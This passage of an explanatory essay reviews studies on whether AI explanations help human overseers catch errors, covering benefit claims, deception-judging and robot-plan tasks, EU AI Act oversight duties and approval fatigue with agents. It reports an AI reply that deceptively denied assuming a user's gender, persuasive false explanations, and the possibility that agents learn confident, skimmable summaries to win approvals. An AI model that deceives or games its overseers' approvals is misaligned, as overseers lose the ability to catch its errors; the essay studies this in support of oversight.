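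Passengers could check the "what" by looking at the road. If the car announces a left turn and goes right, the mistake is obvious, which may be why road conditions made little difference to people's comfort in this case. A wrong "why" is harder to detect, because a car can slow down for many reasons. It can be reasonable to lose confidence in a car that drives well but misreports what it is doing, since it may have misperceived the road and been lucky. But because the study measured ratings of a car that drove equally well throughout, it can't show whether passengers would notice if the car was about to do something dangerous and gave a good reason for it.

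### How a better average can hide missed errors

That second danger, a good reason for a bad output, requires a different measurement. Researchers have to score people separately on the cases where the AI system is right and those where it is wrong, because a single average can be misleading. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, people decide correctly in a share *a* of those cases, and they decide correctly in a share *b* of the cases where the system is wrong, then

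accuracy = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

Suppose a caseworker decides 100 benefit claims with a system that is right about 80 of them. The numbers here are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| System right (80 claims) | 68 correct (85%) | 76 correct (95%) |
| System wrong (20 claims) | 12 correct (60%) | 6 correct (30%) |
| All 100 claims | 80 correct | 82 correct |

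Her employer would see an improvement from 80 to 82 percent and might introduce explanations everywhere. But she is there to catch the system's errors, and she now catches only six of the 20 instead of 12.

The more reliable the system, the more easily average accuracy can hide a large loss on the cases it gets wrong. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, a two-point gain in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right offsets a 38-point loss on the cases it gets wrong. The average also counts every mistake equally. If wrongly stopping a benefit does far more harm than wrongly continuing one, total harm could rise even as average accuracy improves.

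### What 416 people caught

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on an unusually large scale, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether a message from an AI system was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Other items were questions about facts and cultures. Three people judged each item without AI assistance, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of assistance. Each group's answer was the one that most of its three members gave.

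In one kind of assistance, the model Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. In the other, the model Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Correct answers | People alone | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers: Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Suggested answers: Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% |
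| Suggested answers: all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Smaller questions: Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Smaller questions: Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% |
| Smaller questions: all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling by less than a point with suggested answers and rising by two with smaller questions. But of the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet got wrong, people working alone answered about 500 correctly, and people with suggested answers only about 280. The approximate figures are calculated from others in the paper.

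Checking robot plans is the task closest to preventing harm. People working alone correctly rejected 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 percent for people given suggested answers and 84.9 percent for those given smaller questions. Accuracy on safe plans rose with both kinds of assistance, so people with assistance were more likely to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

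To discourage people from simply deferring to the AI system, Shi and colleagues showed the suggested answers in random order and didn't reveal which one the model preferred. Even so, when the model's preferred answer was wrong and a correct one was also on the list, people who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11 percent of the time on the deception items, and 16 percent of the time when they had to judge which of two replies a user had preferred.

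In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted "my demographic trend", and the AI system's answer presumed that the user was male. When then asked directly about the user's gender, the system replied that it had no information. All three people who judged the exchange without assistance correctly called this reply deceptive. Those with assistance also saw a suggestion that the reply was truthful because the system really had no such information. Two of the three accepted it, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. The wording of the false explanation encourages readers to consider the last reply by itself, which makes the explanation seem reasonable.

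With the smaller questions, people often had little left to decide. On the items about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96 percent of the answers. The method was supposed to give people the parts of the task that the model was unsure about, but they mostly reviewed the model's work.

The researchers recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so some of the differences could come from who took part. That is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because a less able group would normally do worse on every kind of item, and these groups did better when the AI system was right. The researchers also judged whether the AI system was "right" by an answer the model gave separately. For some factual items, the model could search the web when giving that answer but not when assisting people, so the advice people saw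 sometimes differed from it.

No participant saw suggested answers without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much of the loss came from the explanations rather than the suggestions themselves. The participants also came from a pool of people who regularly do AI-related tasks, so they may have been more experienced than a typical lay overseer.

### Prose or a probability?

An AI system can also give a probability with its answer, which offers no reasons but may warn the reader that the system is unsure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared such probabilities with written explanations. The participants were university students of science and technology, so they were better prepared than most lay overseers.

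One hundred participants tried to work out the missing picture in ten visual patterns. Twenty worked alone and got 24.6 percent right. The other 80, in four groups of 20, saw an AI system's answer. One group saw only the answer, while the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the system gave to each option. The researchers chose puzzles so that the system was right on six and wrong on four. They defined *recovery* as rejecting a wrong answer from the system and choosing the correct one.

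| Visual puzzles | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

These figures illustrate the formula again. Recovery was more than twice as high with probabilities, yet overall accuracy differed by only about 3.5 points.

People given prose recovered from 13 of the system's wrong answers, and people given probabilities recovered from 30. Each group faced 80 wrong answers (20 people with four each). The paper's August 2026 revision gives p = .055 for recovery across the four groups that saw the system's answers. If the kind of support made no difference, differences among the groups at least this large would still turn up in about 5.5 percent of such experiments. The usual threshold is 5 percent, so the result isn't statistically significant. It doesn't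 establish that probabilities help people catch errors and prose doesn't, but it also doesn't show that the kind of support makes no difference. The difference between prose and probabilities is large and the sample is small, which is a good reason to run a bigger experiment.

The p-value also applies to the four groups together, and picking out the highest and lowest after seeing the results exaggerates the difference between them. Different AI systems helped these two groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers that came with prose, and a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied those that came with probabilities, so one system's errors may have been easier to spot. Cohen and colleagues found that people in this sample recovered from more errors with probabilities than with prose, but the reason could be chance, the system or the format.

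Their next experiment gave the opposite result. Eighty students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks people to analyse short written arguments. The system was again right on six of the ten.

| LSAT questions | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
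| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this study, explanations written by the AI system helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that explanations only persuade. The improvement in overall accuracy was large and statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is harder to assess because the paper reports identical test results for recovery and accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. Even with these explanations, people left more than half of the system's errors uncorrected.

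Probabilities may have helped less here because they were less informative. The language model often gave its answer a very high probability even when the answer was wrong, whereas the probabilities for the visual puzzles were often spread over several options. An overseer who sees "98 percent" on a wrong answer has in effect been given a false explanation, and one that is hard to dispute because it is a number.

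### Does an explanation help by making checking cheaper?

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a theory that could explain why results differ so much. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, so those who accept wrong answers aren't necessarily careless. On this view, an explanation reduces misplaced reliance only if it makes the answer easier to check.

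In a simple version of this argument, a person will check an answer if

*q* · *L* > *c*

where *q* is how likely she thinks it is that the answer is wrong, *L* is what accepting a wrong answer would cost her, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a caseworker thinks that one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and that a wrong one would cost her an hour of extra work later. Checking is then worth up to three minutes of her time. If she needs ten minutes to go through the file, she will approve the recommendation unchecked. An explanation that points to the payslip on which the recommendation depends might cut this to one minute, and she will look.

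But an explanation can also change *q*. If it is fluent and sensible enough to convince her that only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a check is worth just 36 seconds to her, so she won't spend the minute it takes. The same explanation can therefore make checking easier but also make it seem unnecessary. *L* also excludes the harm to the claimant, unless the caseworker takes it into account.

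The contrast between the LSAT and the visual puzzles fits the theory. A reader can compare each step of a written explanation with the written argument. Checking a description of shapes takes more work, because she has to translate it back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest this, but point out that the two experiments also differed in the AI systems, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities, so they can't isolate the cause.

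Two other results also fit. In a fact-checking experiment by Rishub Jain and others, which Shi and colleagues describe, people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the AI system's verdict. The evidence made checking easier, and there was no verdict to make checking seem unnecessary. In an older experiment on shopping searches, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people were more accurate when colours showed how confident the model was in its responses. They were much more likely to look for further information when the colour indicated low confidence. The colours helped people see which responses were worth checking, though they didn't make any single check easier.

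Effort can't be the only reason people don't check explanations, though, because some see no reason to check even when it is easy. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), people asked a language model for help with software. One participant continued to trust it after it had recommended a menu option called Zigzag, which didn't exist. Looking for an item in a menu takes almost no effort. With a more specialised assistant, 14 of the 16 participants assumed that it was correct because its response was well formatted.

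The results for smaller questions in the 416-person study are also hard to reconcile with the theory, because short questions should be easier to check than one long one. One item showed two replies to a user worried about the effects of streaming on art, and people had to choose which one the user had preferred. Three people working alone took 27 to 80 seconds, and all chose correctly. Three others saw a series of smaller questions that Gemini had already answered in favour of the wrong reply. They took 57 to 347 seconds, and all chose wrongly. They may have made a real effort, but on questions that the model had chosen. Across the study, large increases in time didn't consistently improve accuracy.

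A modified version of the theory fits the results better: easy checks help if the reader also has some reason to doubt the particular answer and can check it against something other than the AI system's own account. A payslip, a search result or the text of an argument can contradict the system, but Gemini's answers to its own questions are unlikely to. In the experiment with the highlighted lines, people could check the highlights only against the labels they learned during practice. That was seldom enough. Only six of the 98 people in the two groups with the least accurate highlights described the right pattern.

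Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not lead people to doubt a particular explanation. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Google, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three quarters said they check its output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other sources online. This checking is self-reported, and people who check some of the time may not do so when the output is wrong. Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey in which office workers named lack of time as an obstacle to thinking critically about AI output.

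### Does it help to judge first?

An overseer could also form her own opinion before she sees the AI system's answer. She could then compare the two, and any disagreement would give her a reason to look more closely. Shi and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend doing so and cite earlier work by Buçinca and others on interfaces that make people think before they accept advice.

Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer visual puzzles before seeing any AI output. The students then saw the system's answer, followed by an explanation, and could change their own answers after each.

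| | Own answer | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI system's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. When the system was wrong, they answered correctly about 34 percent of the time, both before and after reading the explanation. Judging first therefore didn't make them use the explanation to find errors, although an experiment with 27 people could have missed a modest effect.

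Everyone in this experiment judged before seeing the system's answer, so the experiment can't show whether judging first was better than seeing the answer immediately. The 34 percent can't be compared with the recovery rates in the larger puzzle experiment either, because the puzzles were different. A proper test would give two groups the same items and the same AI answers, but have only one group commit to an answer beforehand.

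When the AI system disagreed with their first answer, the students who were least confident in that answer switched to the system's answer 82 percent of the time, while the most confident switched 36 percent of the time. Confidence protects people from wrong advice only if it is justified. A confident person who is mistaken will also reject good advice.

An organisation could instead record the person's first judgement and decide later whose answer to use. In the 416-person study, someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the people working alone would have been right on 78.0 percent of the items, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet and 62.5 percent for the people. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers, and even the best rule for choosing between the two sources in each combination did slightly worse on average than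 always using the better one. Agreement among the three people only modestly predicted whether they were right. Given one item they got right and one they got wrong, choosing the item with more agreement would identify the right one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

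## Can developers write explanations that lay overseers can use?

The developers of an AI system usually decide what its explanations contain, and European law will soon require some developers to make their systems understandable to overseers. Few developers have any training in this, and an experiment with 194 graduate students suggests that most would do it badly.

### What European law requires

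The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to *high-risk* systems. These are systems for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, education and migration control, and systems in products that have their own safety rules. Writing software is not a listed purpose, so a European in Lemkin's position probably could not rely on these duties.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can "correctly interpret" the output, override it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 86, someone seriously harmed by a decision that an organisation made using a high-risk system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Neither article includes a test of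 whether the overseer or the affected person has understood.

The organisation that made the decision must provide the explanation, but it may know little about the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. A company builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model and can't get all the technical information it needs. The employer who uses the tool then struggles to oversee it, and job applicants get poorer explanations.

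The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a later chapter, so it may formally apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the postponed part, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

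The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI knew enough about it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

### What 194 developers wrote

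*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a written policy leads developers to produce explanations that patients and nurses can use. The participants were taking a graduate course on building software with machine learning. Most had some data science experience, and all had attended lectures and a practical session on explanation techniques.

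Participants worked for about eight hours on an imaginary low-cost device that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The device uses a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender, and nurses or volunteers would operate it in mobile clinics. They wrote a general explanation of the device, such as a handbook for nurses, and an explanation of a single result, such as a handout for a patient.

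In the first experiment, 124 participants each received one of six versions of a policy. The short versions used a sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that calls for plain language and for explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". The long versions added a list of requirements, such as describing the system's limitations, saying how to report harm, and writing for untrained readers at an eighth-grade level (about age 13). Some versions also gave a purpose, either preserving people's dignity or helping people and AI work together.

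The version of the policy that participants received made no meaningful difference. They were only slightly more likely to describe the model's limitations when their policy required it. They tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not the policy required it, presumably because they knew how. Every participant received a policy, so the experiment can't show whether having one is better than having none.

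Nahar and colleagues found four kinds of failure, and many explanations had more than one.

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not make sense of it, or it was technically wrong | 7% of explanations for patients, 12% of general explanations | A list of numbers for the top row of pixels in the photograph |
| The reader would need to know machine learning | 88% of all explanations | "Confusion matrix", with no plain equivalent |
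| The patient would need to know medical terms | 22% of explanations for patients | "Microaneurysms", with no definition |
| It ignored how people would use the device | 66% of all explanations | Accuracy for each group of patients, without telling nurses which groups need extra care |

Nearly all the explanations for patients included the photograph with some areas highlighted, which standard software can do automatically. Almost half left out what the highlighted areas meant.

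In the second experiment, 70 students from another semester received the long policy, and their grades depended on following it. They met more of its requirements, but only 20 percent stated which personal data the system had used, and 47 percent explained how to report misuse or harm. Of the four failures, only neglecting how people would use the device became significantly less common. The policy required students to mention harms and how to report them, which may explain that improvement.

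### Can a formula measure plain language?

Only four explanations for patients reached the eighth-grade reading level. Nahar and colleagues measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula doesn't measure meaning. "The heat map shows where the net looks" has eight words of one syllable each and scores −0.7, below first-grade level, but few patients would know what it meant. "You may have diabetic retinopathy" scores 14.7, university level, because of its last two words. The low pass rate is therefore partly due to the subject's vocabulary, and a company could meet a reading-level requirement without helping its readers.

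The other judgements came from the researchers, who had interviewed doctors, patients and regulators beforehand. Pairs of raters agreed closely, but no patient or nurse took part. The percentages are therefore expert opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have been stricter than ordinary readers. Even so, a patient could probably do little with a row of pixel values.

One of the better handouts told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the eye, that it could cause blindness, and that the patient should see a specialist urgently. The clinicians the researchers consulted preferred less detail than even the good handouts contained. A short handout suits a patient deciding whether to see a doctor, but it is little use to a nurse who suspects the result is wrong or to someone investigating why the device missed a case.

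Many participants claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed, so asking developers to check their own work is unlikely to be enough. Nahar and colleagues recommend that developers interview their readers, try out drafts on them, and use language models to criticise the drafts, but the experiments didn't test any of these methods. The researchers also tried a language model as a second rater and found it unreliable for part of the rating, apparently the part that dealt with the four failures.

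### Why developers and lay readers judge differently

Some developers may include technical displays because they find them convincing themselves. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on an American university's AI course with 83 online workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants watched three robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots moved identically but explained their actions differently:

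- One gave reasons in ordinary English, for example that it was waiting for a gap between the boulders.
- One announced each action, for example "I will stand still".
- One displayed five numbers without labels.

The numbers were *Q-values*, estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring. All three robots chose the action with the highest Q-value. In one scene the highest was 2.07, for action number 4. Someone who understood the system could tell from the Q-values which action the robot would take, but not why that action had the highest value.

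Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. The AI students preferred the robot that gave reasons. They found the robot with the numbers more intelligent but less understandable than the one that announced its actions, and many believed they could use the numbers to fix it if it failed. The online workers ranked the robot with the numbers last on every quality except intelligence, where they showed no clear preference. One of them wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

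A developer might therefore include an unreadable display in good faith, and a lay overseer might take it as a sign of quality. Reasons in plain English carry a different risk, because they may not describe how the system made its decision. The participants didn't know that the popular robot's reasons came from a separate neural network, which had learned to imitate what a person might say in that situation, and weren't a record of how the robot chose its moves.

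The rankings measure people's impressions, not how well they understood the robots. The students and online workers were similar in age and education but may have differed in ways other than their knowledge of AI.

### Readers from different cultures

Explanations that suit American readers may not suit everyone. Carman and Peters (2024), in *Understanding AI outputs*, distinguish explanations that refer to what is going on inside someone's mind from those that refer to rules or circumstances. For example, we could say that a driver stopped because she believed the light was red and didn't want to break the law, or because the light was red and the law requires drivers to stop. Many psychological studies suggest that people in individualistic societies, which are often Western, prefer explanations that refer to the mind. This preference is less evident in more collectivist societies, such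 as many in Africa and South Asia.

An AI system's diagnosis of flu can also come with either kind of explanation. One might be that the system "thinks" the patient has flu because of her fever and sore throat, and the other might be that her symptoms match the diagnostic criteria developers trained the system on. The Replit agent's "panic" is an explanation of the first kind.

Carman and Peters reviewed more than 200 studies from 2012 to 2022 that tested AI explanations on people. They found no sign in 93.7 percent of the studies that the researchers had considered relevant cultural differences, and 48.1 percent didn't report participants' cultural background. Of the studies that did, 81.3 percent recruited only people from Western, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and 8.4 percent recruited only people from elsewhere. Yet 70.1 percent of the studies that reported cultural background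 extended their conclusions beyond the population they had sampled.

The review shows that researchers have rarely looked for cultural differences. It does not show that such differences affect how well people understand AI systems. People might prefer one kind of explanation to another but learn equally well from both. To find out, researchers would have to give the same explanations and questions to people in several countries.

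### When the overseer has no chance to use the explanation

Even a well-written explanation is of little use to an overseer who has no time to read it or no longer knows enough about the work to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current AI agents put people in this position. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, following its plan and anticipating what could go wrong. The agent produces material faster than she can review it. If it asks for approval 40 times an hour and each explanation takes 90 seconds to read, reading alone will fill the hour. Overloaded users start to approve requests without paying attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue.

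Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseers lose the skills they need. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when needed. The problem could reinforce itself if a developer counts approvals as successes when training the agent. Tired users may approve whatever sounds confident, so the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

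The argument about workload is stronger than the argument about skills. Mitchell and colleagues support the claim that people lose skills with a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, research on students, and programmers' reports of being bored. None of these tracked overseers of AI agents over months to see whether they caught fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop through training only as a possibility.

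They also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, agreeing that these are necessary but pointing out that explanations can be wrong, people rarely study them closely, and no display can relieve fatigue after a long session. Another objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

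### Which of the proposed remedies have researchers tested?

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to agents, such as adding pauses for thought and requesting fewer but more important approvals. They also propose workplace changes, such as training, breaks and barring people from approving output that benefits them. They didn't test any of these proposals. Most come from earlier research, but much of that research was about other kinds of automation.

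| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The overseer records her own view before she sees the AI system's | Buçinca and others tested this in 2021 on single decisions with AI advice. Designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance, but people disliked the most effective ones. |
| The overseer regularly does the work herself | Raja Parasuraman and others tested this in 1996 in a flight simulation. People noticed more failures of an automated system after briefly taking over its task. |
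| The employer plants known errors to see whether the overseer catches them | Experimenters often measure error-catching this way. A missed error shows that there is a problem but doesn't fix it. |
| Software tracks whether the overseer asks for more evidence when more is at stake | Untested: Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea. |
| Software tracks whether the agent's style changes as the overseer tires | Untested: Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea. |

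Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking overseers is also a form of surveillance. People may change their behaviour to score well on whatever is tracked. If an employer checks how long each review takes, staff can leave the page open while they do something else.

The lack of tests on agents is part of a wider gap. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. Researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems at work.

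### One explanation before and after rewriting

Suppose an eye-screening device reported that a patient, Mr Osei, was healthy, and he later lost some of his sight. A complaints officer with no training in medicine or machine learning asks the manufacturer what happened. A developer sends this reply:

> The ResNet50 classifier returned grade 0 (confidence 0.81). SHAP attributions were highest in the peripapillary region. Sensitivity falls from 0.93 to 0.71 on under-exposed images, so the model did not detect the microaneurysms.

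A version for the complaints officer might read:

> On 3 March, the device wrongly reported no diabetic eye disease in Mr Osei's left eye. An eye doctor has since found early damage in the same photograph. The photograph was too dark. When we brightened it and changed nothing else, the device reported the damage. The device does not check brightness, so it gave the nurse no warning. In our tests, the device missed 7 of every 100 diseased eyes when the photograph was bright enough, and 29 of every 100 when it was too dark. We do not know whether earlier treatment would have saved more of Mr Osei's sight. An eye specialist would have to judge that. You can ask us for both photographs and both results. Until we add a brightness check, the clinic should retake any dark photograph.

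| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| It begins with what the device reported and says that this was wrong. | The developer's reply never clearly states that there was an error. |
| It leaves out the technical and medical terms. | The officer would have to look up almost every noun. |
| "Did not see" becomes "reported". | The officer can check what the device reported, but not what it "saw". |
| It adds the test with the brightened photograph. | A higher error rate for dark photographs in general doesn't show what went wrong with this one. |
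| It mentions the missing brightness check. | The officer learns about a design fault that the manufacturer can fix, and is less likely to blame only the nurse. |
| It leaves out the confidence of 0.81 and turns the sensitivities into missed cases per 100. | The officer might take 0.81 as a sign of quality, and missed cases are what the complaint is about. |
| It says what the manufacturer doesn't know. | Readers often fail to notice what an explanation leaves out. |
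| It offers the photographs and says what the clinic should do now. | The officer can ask an independent doctor to check the account, and the clinic can protect other patients. |

To produce this version, someone had to ask a doctor to look at the photograph again and run the device on a brighter copy, so better wording alone would not have been enough. The new version is also more than four times as long, which is reasonable for an officer investigating one complaint but not for a user who must approve an agent's next action every 90 seconds.
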